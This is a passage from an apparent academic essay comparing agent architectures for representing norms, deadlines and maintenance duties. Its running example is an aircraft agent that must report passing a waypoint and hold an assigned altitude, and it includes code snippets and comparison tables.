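In the BOID architecture (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001), obligations form a component alongside beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component contains rules whose outputs can conflict. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) describes how such an agent merges all four into goals. *BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022), a later version of the architecture, restates the aim of producing goals that an ordinary planner can pursue.

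Suppose that U has passed ALPHA and that the wind is better at 4,000 feet. Its components could contain these rules:

| Component | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The radio has failed | U does not report |
| Obligations | U has passed ALPHA | U reports |
| Obligations | The altitude instruction is in force | U is at 5,000 feet |
| Desires | The wind is better at 4,000 feet | U is at 4,000 feet |

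U finds the highest-ranking rule whose condition holds and whose output does not contradict what U has already derived, adds that output, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. If obligations rank above desires, U derives "at 5,000 feet" first, which blocks the desire to be at 4,000. If desires rank higher, U descends to 4,000 feet.

The ranking determines what type of agent U is. An agent that ranks obligations above desires is social, and one that ranks them the other way around is selfish. A realistic agent ranks beliefs above everything else. If U's radio has failed, a realistic U concludes that it does not report and drops the output of the reporting duty, while an unrealistic U would plan as if its report were going out.

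In a BOID agent, obligations produce goals directly, without the agent needing a desire to obey. Whether the agent keeps those goals depends on the obligations' rank. Broersen and colleagues also include feedback loops through which the agent considers the effects of its actions before it commits.

This design is weak because the designer fixes the ranking in advance. An agent that always puts obligations above desires would hold 5,000 feet even if it had a desire to descend to avoid another aircraft. The designer could rank collision avoidance above the altitude instruction, but would have to foresee every such case. After the merger, "U is at 5,000 feet" also looks the same in the table whether it comes from an obligation or a desire, so U has to record each goal's source to determine whether dropping it is a violation.

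### Norms that have to become desires

In the n-BDI architecture, which Criado, Argente and colleagues present in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, an agent's compliance with a norm depends on the circumstances. The architecture keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in separate stores called contexts, each with its own logic. Another context holds the norms in force, and a fifth holds the particular obligations and prohibitions that are currently active.

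Bridge rules take premises from some contexts and place a conclusion in another. For U, one bridge rule combines the reporting norm with the belief that U has passed ALPHA, and places the obligation to report ALPHA in the context for active obligations. Another turns this obligation into a desire to report if U is willing to comply.

Criado and colleagues argue for keeping norms separate from the agent's other attitudes and from active obligations because this makes the reasoning easier to explain, and because norms and obligations are defined differently and change in different ways. The first reason is convenience. The second supports separating norms from the obligations they produce, but it does not rule out treating norms as beliefs.

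The main example is a fireman under a norm to abort a rescue when it becomes too risky. Every entry has a degree between 0 and 1, and the fireman reasons in four steps.

1. Three experts rate the norm's importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The fireman combines the ratings, giving less weight to the outlier, and gets 0.64.
2. He believes with a certainty of 0.5 that the rescue is risky, and he is sure that he is acting as a fireman. The relevance of the obligation is 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.
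3. He compares the consequences of obeying and disobeying. He has a 0.5 chance of surviving if he aborts and a 0.25 chance of saving another victim if he continues, and he values both outcomes at 1. His willingness to obey is 0.5/(1 + 0.5) − 0.25/(1 + 0.25), or about 0.13. The 1 in each denominator stands for the act itself, which is certain to follow from his choice but has no value for him.
4. Since 0.13 is above a threshold of 0.05, he forms a desire to abort. Its strength is 0.32 × 0.13, or about 0.04. He then drops his intention to continue and leaves the building.

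The motive comes from step 3, so U stays silent if it has no desires that a report would serve and expects no sanction. Its willingness to report is then 0, even if every expert rates the norm's importance at 1. If U is certain of a sanction for disobeying and rejects that sanction completely, the average value of disobeying is (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5, and its willingness rises to 0.5. The designer could also motivate U by giving it a desire to stay clear of other aircraft and a belief that reporting helps. But U would never report just because it recognises the controller's authority, which is what Castelfranchi thinks norms ideally require.

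The altitude duty is easier to express in n-BDI than in NPL(s). An n-BDI norm has an expiry condition, so U can desire to be at 5,000 feet for as long as the instruction lasts.

Criado and colleagues simulated rescues on grids where fire spread by one square at each step. They compared n-BDI firemen with a fireman that ignored the norm and one that aborted at a fixed level of risk. In the table, the first percentage is relative to an estimate of how many victims a fireman could save. Success is the product of the two survival rates.

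| Fireman | Victims saved | Fireman survived | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Aborts at a fixed risk | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| n-BDI, values all lives equally | 87.83% | 76.8% | 66.76% |
| n-BDI, values its own life more | 84.22% | 79.8% | 66.17% |
| n-BDI, values victims' lives more | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

The best n-BDI fireman was less than four percentage points ahead of the fixed rule, and some of that gain may come from having more information rather than from the way the agent represents norms. The fireman estimated its chances from its distance to the door and to the victims, while the fixed rule used only the number of neighbouring squares on fire. The results do show that a designer can change how an agent responds to a norm by changing what the agent values, without rewriting the norm.

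*Normative rational agents*, by Tufiş and Ganascia, describes a simpler version without degrees. The agent stores a norm when it detects one, but has "not yet adhered to it". Once the norm's condition holds, the agent checks whether the obligation is consistent with its other active norms and its intentions. If it is, the obligation automatically becomes a desire. If not, the agent compares how bad each option's consequences would be. Under this design, U would report ALPHA without any prior interest in doing so.

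### Norms written into plans

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck took a more direct route in *Norm-based behaviour modification in BDI agents* (2009). Their agent changes its own plan library when it accepts a norm. It creates a plan for an obligation, and it suppresses existing plans that contain an action forbidden by a prohibition. When U receives the reporting norm, it could add

```
+passed(P, T) : reporting_point(P) <- !report(P).
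```

This plan is almost the same as the hard-wired one U could have had from the start, except that U adds it during the flight. Having the plan is enough to motivate U, without a desire or a calculation.

The altitude duty shows the danger of suppressing plans. If U treats the duty as a ban on climbing and descending, it suppresses every plan that contains either action. When a gust then pushes it down to 4,900 feet, it has no plan for climbing back. It also loses its plans for avoiding other aircraft by changing altitude. Winikoff and colleagues note that such an agent cannot decide to violate a norm. *BDI reasoning with normative considerations* objects more broadly that designs that guide plan choice can restrict an agent's autonomy more than the norms require.

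Winikoff and colleagues keep the idea of turning norms into plans but leave the choice open. They translate each norm into a goal with one plan for obeying it, one for violating it and one for cases where it doesn't apply. The programmer then inserts this goal at the point in the agent's other plans where the norm matters. After U passes ALPHA, it would take on the goal `check_report`:

```
+!check_report : best(check_report, p1) <- true.
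+!check_report : best(check_report, p2) <- !report(alpha).
```

U violates the norm by doing nothing in the first plan and obeys it in the second. The condition `best` holds if U prefers no other applicable plan, so U's motive comes from its preferences.

Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a passenger who needs a train ticket. The ticket costs 1, and the expected cost of a fine is 1.5. A passenger who values contributing to public transport counts half the ticket price, compares 0.5 with 1.5, and buys the ticket. A passenger who resents paying counts double the price, compares 2 with 1.5, and travels without a ticket. If driving is cheap enough, the norm can also make a passenger take the car. All of this runs in standard Jason, whereas most of the earlier designs that Winikoff and colleagues compare require changes to the agent platform.

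The method has trouble with the altitude duty. "U must not leave 5,000 feet" prohibits a condition, and to avoid a condition an agent has to predict whether a plan will bring it about. BDI platforms do not provide such predictions. Winikoff and colleagues suggest prohibiting the actions that lead to the condition instead. That works if U would leave 5,000 feet only by choosing to climb or descend, but not if a gust moves it. The programmer must also find the places where each norm applies, which is hard for a norm that arrives in mid-flight.

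### A drone with facts and rules in one program

The altitude duty is much easier to express in *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for steering drones. The system's "constitution" is a single probabilistic logic program that contains traffic rules, sensor data and map data. A map entry can give a 20 per cent chance that the drone is over a red block, and a sensor entry can give the drone's speed as a bell curve around 0.3 metres per second.

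In the team's test area, the drone had to stay off red blocks, keep its distance from yellow ones and fly slower than 0.8 metres per second over green ones. The rules contain no word for "must". The rule about red blocks, for example, looks like this:

```
rule_1(X) :- \+ over(X, red).
```

It defines which states comply with the rule. The symbol `\+` means "not". The drone complies with the constitution if it satisfies all three rules. In Kohaut and colleagues' sample program, the probability of compliance is about 0.8, mainly because of the 20 per cent chance that the drone is over a red block.

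A drone could calculate this probability and still fly wherever it liked. The motive comes from the route planner, which minimises the total cost of the states along a path:

cost of a state = −α log P(compliance) + other costs, such as time

The first term is 0 when compliance is certain and grows without limit as the probability of compliance approaches 0. In the experiments α was 2, so a state with a probability of 0.8 added about 0.45 to the cost and one with a probability of 0.5 added about 1.39. With α set to 0, the drone would have the same beliefs about the rules, but they would not affect its choice of route.

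The controller also learns from test flights how far the drone tends to stray from its intended position at different speeds and headings. Kohaut and colleagues call this self-doubt. The planner averages the probability of compliance over the places where the drone may end up, so it leaves more room around obstacles when the drone flies fast.

In tests, the Constitutional Controller flew a small quadcopter between two landing sites 15 times at each of three speeds and never crashed. An earlier planner with the same rules and map, but no self-doubt, crashed in 11 of its 45 flights, all at the highest speed, when the drone hit yellow blocks along the shortest route. In another test, the Constitutional Controller chose its own speed, and it slowed down before the green blocks and sped up after them.

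The comparison is good evidence for modelling a drone's own inaccuracy. Both planners used the same rules and map, so it isn't evidence for or against putting facts and rules in one program. The experiment does show that a real aircraft can follow traffic rules stored in the same program as its perceptions.

U's altitude duty would suit this controller well. A rule could count a state as compliant if U is close enough to 5,000 feet, and the planner would apply it to every state on the route. The duty to report passing ALPHA is harder this time, because whether U has reported in time depends on what it did earlier, and because a radio call is not a location the planner can route through. The designer would have to add the time since passing ALPHA and a record of the report to each state's description, and give the planner a way to choose when to transmit.

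### What moves the agent

A critic of normative beliefs could object that, as the example of the aviation historian suggests, a belief alone never moves an agent. Philosophers in the tradition of Hume hold that action also requires a desire. Each design adds something to the belief or to the norm:

| Design | What leads from the duty to action | Can the agent refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| JaCaMo and NPL(s) | A plan that starts when the obligation appears | Yes, if the programmer wrote a plan for refusing |
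| BOID | The rank of obligations | Only if something of higher rank conflicts |
| n-BDI | Desires that compliance serves, or dislike of a sanction | Yes, after comparing consequences |
| Meneguzzi and Luck | A new plan for the obligation | No |
| Winikoff and colleagues | Preferences between obeying and violating | Yes |
| Constitutional Controller | The weight α in the cost of a route | Yes, if complying costs too much |

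In JaCaMo, too, a belief about an obligation is not enough to make an agent act. The agent's plan determines how it responds, a role that a Humean assigns to desire. Carol commits to `mColaborator` as soon as she believes that she must, with no desire in between. Her belief about `mBib` has the same form, but her plan for it only prints a message.

The objection is therefore right that an agent needs plans, preferences or costs, as well as beliefs, in order to act. But this is as true of beliefs about facts as of beliefs about norms, so it is not an argument against storing norms as beliefs. If U's altimeter reads 4,000 feet and U has no plan that responds to the reading, U will not climb.

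The designs differ in how well they motivate U to follow norms that nobody foresaw. A general plan in Jason can turn any obligation into a goal, and U will then comply whenever it knows how to achieve that goal. In n-BDI, a new norm has an effect only if U already cares about its consequences. Under the method of Winikoff and colleagues, somebody must describe the drawbacks of obeying and violating each new norm before U can compare them.

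### What a separate store is worth

Norms are easier to inspect when they are stored separately from facts. An engineer can read the De Jure of an NPL(s) agent without searching through its sensor data. But a consistent label is almost as good, since a query for every entry headed `obligation` lists U's current duties. Inspection is hardest when the agent keeps a norm only as a plan. The plan that makes U report ALPHA does not record whether the duty came from a controller, a regulation or the programmer's preference.

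To set priorities, the agent must also tell obligations from desires. BOID does this by keeping them in separate components, but U could apply the same ranking to labelled entries in one list. Giving all obligations the same rank is too crude for an aircraft, because U should rank an instruction to avoid a collision above one to send a routine report.

An agent's autonomy depends on whether it can believe it has a duty without adopting it, and depends little on whether norms and facts share a store. Carol keeps her obligations among her beliefs and still ignores one, while Meneguzzi and Luck's agent cannot knowingly disobey.

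Separate stores also have drawbacks, including duplicate reasoning. An NPL(s) program can contain its own facts and inference rules alongside those in the agent's belief base. If both define what counts as a reporting point and an engineer corrects only one, U may believe that ALPHA is a reporting point while its norm engine derives no duty to report it.

Synchronisation is a more serious problem. Suppose the controller clears U to climb to 7,000 feet. With a single list, U deletes the old duty and adds the new one. In n-BDI, the old duty may also have produced a desire and an intention, and U has to remove those too, or it will try to be at two altitudes at once. In an earlier paper, *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, Criado, Argente and colleagues acknowledge that bridge rules can add an active obligation but cannot delete it when it expires. They had the agent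 search for the most coherent set of beliefs and norms and ignore obligations outside that set. The later version of n-BDI more simply subtracts the agent's certainty that the obligation has expired from the obligation's relevance. If the relevance was 0.9 and U is only 60 per cent sure it heard the new clearance correctly, the old duty keeps a relevance of 0.3.

A single list leaves U fewer copies to update, though U still has to drop the goal it formed from the old duty. For an agent like U, whose duties change by radio during a flight, labelled entries in one belief base are the better default. A separate file makes more sense for general rules that stay the same between flights.

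## Duties with a deadline: reporting in time

At *t* = 300, U believes `obliged(u, achieve, reported(alpha), 360)`. This belief is about the present, even though the report lies in the future, because U has had the duty since it passed ALPHA. If U stays silent, the prediction "U will report by *t* = 360" turns out to be false, but it was still true that U must report by then, and U has violated a duty.

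An entry of this kind involves two periods, one in which U has the duty and one in which it has to act. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, describe earlier work that calls these the external and the internal time of a norm. For ALPHA, both periods run from *t* = 300 to *t* = 360. The periods differ if the controller tells U at *t* = 100 to report its fuel between *t* = 300 and *t* = 360. U then has the duty from *t* = 100, but a fuel report at *t* = 200 would not fulfil it.

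A duty to do something at some point needs a deadline, or it is almost impossible to violate. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, give the example of a seller who must hand over a receipt. If the rule sets no deadline, she can always say she will do it later.

### The parts of a timed obligation

*A normative programming language for multi-agent organisations* introduced NPL, the language that Yan and colleagues later extended with sanctions. Its form `obligation(a, m, g, d)` has a place for most of what a timed obligation needs:

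| Part | U's report | Place in NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | U | `a` |
| Trigger | U passes a reporting point | The condition of the norm |
| Content | U has reported the point | `g` |
| Deadline | 60 seconds after the trigger | `d` |
| Ending condition | The controller waives the report | `m`, which must stay true |

The trigger belongs to the norm, so the obligation itself does not record why U has it. With a waiver as the ending condition, the norm could be:

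```
norm n1: reporting_point(P) & passed(P, T)
    -> obligation(u, not waived(P), reported(P), '60 seconds').
```

According to moise-lang, the project that maintains NPL, the obligation becomes active as soon as the norm's condition is true. It then ends in one of three states:

- **Fulfilled**, if `g` comes true before the deadline.
- **Unfulfilled**, if the deadline comes first.
- **Inactive**, if `m` becomes false before either happens.

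If the controller waives the report at *t* = 330, the obligation becomes inactive, so U no longer has to report and has done nothing wrong. A waiver at *t* = 370 comes too late, because the obligation is already unfulfilled.

The US rule on position reports also has an ending condition, though a programmer can easily put it in the wrong place. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, while an aircraft is under radar control, its pilot need only report the points the controller specifically requests. Suppose U passes ALPHA at *t* = 300 and comes under radar control at *t* = 330. If the programmer writes this exception into the norm's condition, U still owes the report, because it was not under radar control when the duty arose. If the programmer writes it into `m`, the duty ends at *t* = 330. The word "while" fits `m` slightly better, but a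 programmer should ask the regulator.

### From *t* = 300 to *t* = 361

In Jason, three plans are enough to keep a record of the duty:

```
+passed(P, T) : reporting_point(P)
    <- +obliged(u, achieve, reported(P), T+60).

+reported(P)[time(S)] : obliged(u, achieve, reported(P), D) & S <= D
    <- -obliged(u, achieve, reported(P), D);
       +fulfilled(reported(P), D).

+clock(T) : obliged(u, achieve, reported(P), D) & T > D
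    <- +unfulfilled(reported(P), D).
```

The norm is now a plan instead of a rule with `:-`. With the rule, U would keep deriving the duty after reporting, because `passed(alpha, 300)` stays true for the rest of the flight. Another plan, which starts when U adds the obligation, sends the report.

U passes ALPHA at *t* = 300. Leaving out altitude and source labels, its belief base is then:

```
clock(300).
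reporting_point(alpha).
passed(alpha, 300).
obliged(u, achieve, reported(alpha), 360).
```

From *t* = 301 to *t* = 339 only the clock entry changes. If U reports at *t* = 340, the base becomes:

```
clock(340).
reporting_point(alpha).
passed(alpha, 300).
reported(alpha)[time(340)].
fulfilled(reported(alpha), 360).
```

After that, again, only the clock entry changes, and nothing special happens at *t* = 360.

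Now suppose U sends nothing. At *t* = 360 the base is the same as at *t* = 300 except for the clock. One second later it is:

```
clock(361).
reporting_point(alpha).
passed(alpha, 300).
obliged(u, achieve, reported(alpha), 360).
unfulfilled(reported(alpha), 360).
```

Because no sensor detects a missing report, U infers the violation from the time and a duty that is still on its list. It therefore needs a clock that raises events. If the clock froze at *t* = 350, U would never record a violation, although the controller would notice one.

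Reading the clock too rarely causes a subtler fault. Suppose U reads the time every five seconds, at 358 and then at 363, and sends its report at *t* = 362. Without the test `S <= D`, U would mark the duty as fulfilled before it noticed that the deadline had passed. The test prevents this, and U records the violation at *t* = 363, although the deadline had already passed by *t* = 361. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk allow for such delays in their theory, and propose matching the longest gap between clock readings to how often an organisation checks for violations.

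It is also unclear when a violation begins. U's plans treat a report at exactly *t* = 360 as on time, so the first second of violation is 361. If time is continuous, there is no first moment of violation, because there is always another moment between 360 and any later one. Dignum and Kuiper (1998), in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, found that deadline definitions that assume time moves in separate steps do not simply carry over to continuous time. A program works in steps, so for U this is mostly a matter of choosing `>` or `>=` and telling the controller which.

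### Whether the duty outlives its deadline

At *t* = 361, U's base contains both the duty and the violation. Only some duties should remain after their deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk contrast a payment, which the debtor still owes after the due date, with a wedding cake, which is no longer needed after the wedding. In their framework, the designer therefore lists the norms whose obligations end at the deadline.

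A late position report is still useful to the controller, so U's duty to report should remain after the deadline. U then needs one more plan, which deletes the `obliged` entry when U sends a late report and leaves `unfulfilled` in place.

In NPL, "unfulfilled" is a final state for an obligation, so a designer who wants a late report has to create a new duty. The example program of Yan and colleagues links duties in this way. Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and there is no emergency, the program creates a fine, which Bob must collect within two seconds. If Bob fails, the program creates a sanction to remove him from the system. U's missed deadline could similarly trigger a duty to report ALPHA within the next 30 seconds.

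### An old report that discharges a new duty

Suppose the controller has U fly a circuit, so that it passes ALPHA again at *t* = 900 and owes a second report by *t* = 960. Akinkunmi and Babalola point out a fault in notations that write an obligation as just an action and a deadline, ob(*a*, *d*). U's belief base still contains the report from *t* = 340, which is an action of the right type before *t* = 960, so a program that checks only for such an action will count the second duty as already fulfilled.

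U could delete each report once it has served its purpose, but it then couldn't tell the controller whether it had reported the first time. Akinkunmi and Babalola instead give every obligation five parts: the agent, what it must do, the situation that created the duty, a time constraint relative to that situation, and an identifier for the norm. The second report then belongs to the second passing. The identifier also lets the program name the rule that U broke and check whether it was in force at the time.

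Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, solve the problem with a time window. Their program creates a separate instance of the norm each time the trigger occurs, and only actions between the trigger and the deadline count. A report at *t* = 340 therefore does not count for the window from 900 to 960.

The window is not enough to keep two duties apart if U turns round quickly and passes ALPHA at *t* = 300 and *t* = 330, because a single report at *t* = 340 is inside both windows. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk discuss a similar case, in which a driver gets two fines of 50 euros with different due dates. They keep the fines apart by pairing each duty with its deadline. But another of their rules ends every duty with a given content as soon as that content is true, whatever the deadline, so one payment settles both fines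 if the content is only "has paid 50 euros".

The old report can cause the same fault in their framework. A norm creates no duty if its content is already true, so if `reported(alpha)` has been true since *t* = 340, U acquires no second duty at *t* = 900.

The simplest fix is to make the content more exact. If `reported(alpha, 300)` means that U has reported passing ALPHA at *t* = 300, a report of that passing cannot count as a report of another. The US rule already does this by requiring pilots to report the time and altitude of each passing.

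Unique labels can hide conflicts between norms. *Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, gives the example of a researcher who has a duty to pay a conference fee and is then banned from paying for any conference. If the two violations have unrelated labels, the logic no longer detects the conflict. Content such as `reported(alpha, 300)` avoids this problem because a program can still identify that it concerns a report and compare it with a ban on radio calls.

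### A report that nobody receives

The content `reported(alpha)` could mean that U has transmitted the report or that the controller has received it. If it means transmission, U fulfils its duty even if its antenna is broken. If it means reception, U cannot check on its own whether it has done its duty, and somebody else's mistake can cause it to violate that duty.

Someone else could also do U's duty for it. Dignum and colleagues describe a person who is supposed to write the introduction to a paper but puts it off until a tired co-author writes it. To specify who must bring about the result, they use an operator E<sub>*a*</sub>*ρ*, "agent *a* sees to it that *ρ*", in the content of the duty. If another pilot tells the controller that U has passed ALPHA, the controller has the information, but U has not seen to it that the controller has it. Whether U still owes a report depends on what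 the report is for. The other pilot's message is enough if the controller only needs U's position, but U must still report if the controller also wants to know that U's radio works.

For an aircraft, it would be wrong to leave this to a single entry, so U should keep two:

```
sent(report(alpha, 300), 340).
acknowledged(report(alpha, 300), 344).
```

U can then treat its duty as obtaining an acknowledgement, and resend the report if none arrives. It cannot tell whether the report or the reply was lost, but repeating a position report does little harm. U should start early enough to leave time for a second attempt. If it waits ten seconds for a reply, a first attempt at *t* = 358 is too late to allow another.

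### A deadline that may never come

Some deadlines are events that may never happen. Suppose the controller tells U to report its fuel before crossing a point called BRAVO, but may later send U by another route. Dignum and colleagues, who also wrote *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (2004), express such a duty as O<sub>*a*</sub>(*ρ* ≤ *δ*), meaning that agent *a* must achieve *ρ* before *δ* comes true. They see three options for a duty whose *δ* never comes true. The duty could be impossible, it could exist without any force, or the agent could still have to comply at some point.

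Under their simple definition, U has the duty if, in every possible future, a violation occurs whenever U reaches BRAVO without having reported. This gives the duty no force, because if U never reaches BRAVO, the condition holds trivially and U can't violate it. Another unwelcome result is that U counts as having a duty to transmit its engine data before BRAVO if it is certain to do so, since no future contains a crossing without the data. Dignum and colleagues attribute this to the definition requiring a violation after every failure but allowing violations without a prior failure.

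Their causal definition adds that link. U has the duty if two things hold in every possible future:

1. U eventually reaches BRAVO, and there is no violation before then.
2. Either U reports before BRAVO and no violation ever follows, or it does not report and there is a violation from BRAVO onwards.

This removes the false duty to transmit engine data, but the first condition is too strict for U. As long as the controller might still send U by another route, U is not certain to reach BRAVO and so has no duty to report. The second condition is also too strict, because the marker for a violation names only the agent. If in one possible future U reports in time and then breaks its altitude instruction, a violation follows the report, and U again has no duty to report. Dignum and colleagues suggest tying each violation to a particular obligation, which would solve this second problem.

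A designer can avoid the first problem by adding a time, as in "before BRAVO, and by *t* = 600 at the latest", because a set time always arrives. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk explicitly require this in their theory. NPL accepts either a time or a condition as the deadline.

### Deadlines that move

Most of U's deadlines are relative to a trigger, and if the trigger lasts, the deadline can keep moving later. Suppose a norm requires U to report within 60 seconds if its fuel is low, and the fuel stays low for the rest of the flight. If the program applied the norm afresh every second, the deadline would always be 60 seconds away.

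When a norm applies repeatedly, each new application can push the deadline back, which Hindriks and van Riemsdijk call deadline shifting. In their example, people must leave a building within ten minutes when an alarm rings, and the alarm keeps ringing. The deadline should stay fixed, so the norm should block its own later applications. But if a person announces over a loudspeaker that everyone must leave within ten minutes, and repeats the announcement two minutes later, the deadline arguably moves by two minutes, because the later announcement cancels the earlier duty and creates a new one. The designer has to specify which norms block and which cancel. The theory rules out endless chains of cancellations, since they would amount to having no deadline.

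Shams and colleagues count the deadline from the end of the triggering action. If a sensor starts detecting an earthquake shock at time 3 and detection takes one unit of time, a ban on building shelters for three units lasts until time 7. They also offer two ways of counting the required action, which give different results when the action is slow. Suppose U takes eight seconds to speak its report. U can start as late as *t* = 359 if it only has to start before the deadline, but no later than *t* = 351 if it also has to finish before the deadline.

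| | What sets the deadline | Report at exactly *t* = 360 | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignum and colleagues, causal definition | A condition that comes true in every future | Late | The duty ends and the violation is permanent |
| Hindriks and van Riemsdijk | The time of the trigger plus an allowance | On time | The duty ends or continues, depending on the norm |
| Shams and colleagues | The end of the triggering action plus an allowance | Late | The violation adds a fixed cost to the plan |

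The real-time semantics of Hindriks and van Riemsdijk fits U best because U's duties depend on clock times and some remain in force after their deadlines. The content of each duty must still name the particular passing.

### Scheduling before time runs out

An agent can keep perfect records of its deadlines and still miss one because it was busy with something else. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, present N-2APL, an agent language whose interpreter schedules plans to prevent this where it can. A duty arrives as a message with four parts:

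```
obligation(u, reported(alpha), 360, explain_delay)
```

The last part is the sanction. The interpreter turns the duty into a goal with a deadline and gives it a priority that depends on how much U wants to avoid the sanction. U's own goals also have priorities. The programmer states how long each plan takes and marks plans that cannot run at the same time, such as two radio calls. Other plans can run in parallel.

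Suppose that at *t* = 310 U has two calls to make on the same frequency:

| Call | Duration | Deadline | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report ALPHA | 20 seconds | 360 | High |
| Ask for a shorter route | 25 seconds | 350 | Low |

The interpreter first schedules the more important call, the report, from 310 to 330. It then adds the request. Because the request has the earlier deadline, the interpreter places it before the report, from 310 to 335, and moves the report to 335–355. Both calls meet their deadlines, so U makes the less important one first.

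U can fit in both calls only if it starts the first by *t* = 315. If it has started neither by *t* = 320, whichever call it makes second would end at 365, which is too late for the report and after the request's deadline of 350. The interpreter therefore drops the request and schedules the report from 320 to 340. If U gave the route priority over avoiding the sanction, it would drop the report instead, and would know at *t* = 320 that it was going to violate its duty.

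N-2APL always ranks one important goal above any number of less important ones. Shams and colleagues add up values instead, so a plan that achieves a goal worth 18 and breaks a norm with a penalty of 5 scores 13. Adding up is more flexible, since ten minor duties can outweigh one major one. But Alechina and colleagues show that finding the best schedule is then NP-complete, while the time N-2APL needs grows only with the square of the number of plans. The faster method may well be better for an aircraft that has only seconds to choose a plan.

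Because N-2APL trades optimality for speed, it can drop more plans than necessary even when all are equally important. If one plan conflicts with two others that are compatible with each other, N-2APL may keep the one and drop the two, because it only guarantees that no dropped plan could be added without displacing something at least as important. It also assumes that the programmer knows in advance how long each plan takes, which is doubtful on a busy frequency.

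N-2APL also drops any plan that would finish late, because the agent will suffer the sanction anyway. This suits a conference review but not a position report. U would send no report just when the controller most needs one, unless the designer adds a separate duty to report even after the deadline.

*Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) brought similar scheduling to Jason in a system called N-Jason. When an agent receives a duty that the programmer did not foresee, N-Jason checks whether the agent already has a plan for the required action. An aircraft with a general plan for reporting points could therefore handle a duty to report a point that was new to it.

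A schedule can meet the 60-second deadline and still break the actual US rule, which requires a report "as soon as possible". At *t* = 310, U could have reported immediately, but the interpreter put the request for a shorter route first and delayed the report by 25 seconds. A designer who wants to follow the US rule should also require U to report its position before making any call that can wait.

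### Telling others when something is over

Pilots must report more than their position. The same US rule requires them to report unforecast weather and anything else relevant to the safety of the flight. A neighbouring rule requires them to report failures of navigation or communication equipment, how far the failure limits them, and what help they want. These duties arise when the pilot learns something the controller may not know.

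Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of teamwork explains why partners need such duties. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but only the drivers in a convoy are doing something together. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) write that members of a team must be aware of the state of the joint effort and care about it.

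Suppose U and a second aircraft, V, are searching for a missing boat, and U finds it. If U had only its own goal of finding the boat, it could now fly home while V went on searching. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe Cohen and Levesque's account, in which a member who comes to believe that the team has achieved its goal, or never will, gets a new goal of making this a mutual belief of the team. The same applies if U learns that the boat has sunk or was never missing.

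A designer could write this as a timed obligation:

```
+learned(over(search), T)
    <- +obliged(u, achieve, acknowledged(v, over(search)), T+30).
```

Something U learns triggers the duty, so the duty can arise without any change in the world outside U. The duty requires an acknowledgement because a message that V never receives creates no mutual belief. Even an acknowledgement only approximates mutual belief, since U then knows that V has heard, but V does not know whether its reply arrived. The designer added the 30-second deadline.

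U and its controller are less of a team than U and V. They have different jobs, and U reports because a regulation requires it. But the controller also relies on beliefs about U that only U can correct, and a deadline helps with this. If the controller knows that a report on ALPHA is due by *t* = 360, silence at *t* = 361 is a sign that something is wrong, whereas silence would mean very little if the duty to report had no deadline.

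If U's radio has failed, U cannot fulfil any duty to communicate. US regulations cover this under *IFR operations: Two-way radio communications failure*. A pilot in clear weather continues by sight and lands as soon as practicable. In cloud, according to the eCFR, the pilot follows the last assigned route and flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for that part of the route, and any that the controller has said to expect. If the controller assigned U 5,000 feet and told it to expect 7,000, and the minimum is below 7,000, U and the controller can both work out without further contact that U will fly at 7,000 feet.

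## Duties to keep a condition: maintaining altitude

One radio call fulfils U's duty to report ALPHA, but the duty to maintain 5,000 feet lasts until the controller clears U to another altitude, so no single act can fulfil it.

### Every moment until release

Suppose a duty starts at time *a* and concerns a condition *q*. An achievement obligation with the deadline *d* and a maintenance obligation that ends at *r* then differ mainly in one word:

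- Achievement: *q* is true at some moment from *a* to *d*.
- Maintenance: *q* is true at every moment from *a* to *r*.

U can violate a maintenance obligation before *r* but cannot fulfill it until then. Ten minutes of level flight show only that U has complied so far, so `fulfilled` would be the wrong entry until the new clearance arrives.

Temporal logic, the logic of statements whose truth changes over time, has two operators that could express the duty, and Webster and colleagues define both. The operators differ when the clearance never arrives. "*Level* until *cleared*" requires U to stay level until the clearance comes and also requires the clearance to come, so U would fail in its duty if the controller never sent one. "*Cleared* releases *level*" is the better choice because it requires only that U stay level up to the clearance, however long that takes.

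### Obligation or prohibition

A duty to be at 5,000 feet throughout a period looks the same as a ban on being anywhere else during it. This follows from the rule that forbidding something means requiring its opposite:

F(at some moment, not *q*) = O(at every moment, *q*)

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built simulated agents that learn norms by watching each other gather apples and clean a river. They hold that the distinction between prohibitions and obligations is not fundamental, because negating the effect converts one into the other. The negation also turns "some" into "every", which is easy to overlook. Oldenburg and Tan still write maintenance norms as prohibitions, such as not emptying the orchard, and achievement norms as obligations with a time limit, such as paying the cleaner within 30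 steps.

In this notation, an agent discharges an obligation as soon as its condition is true. If a designer negated only the effect of the ban on being away from 5,000 feet, U would have a duty to be at 5,000 feet at least once before the time limit. U would fulfil it immediately and could then descend. To keep the ban's meaning, the designer has to set the limit to one step and have the obligation arise again at every step.

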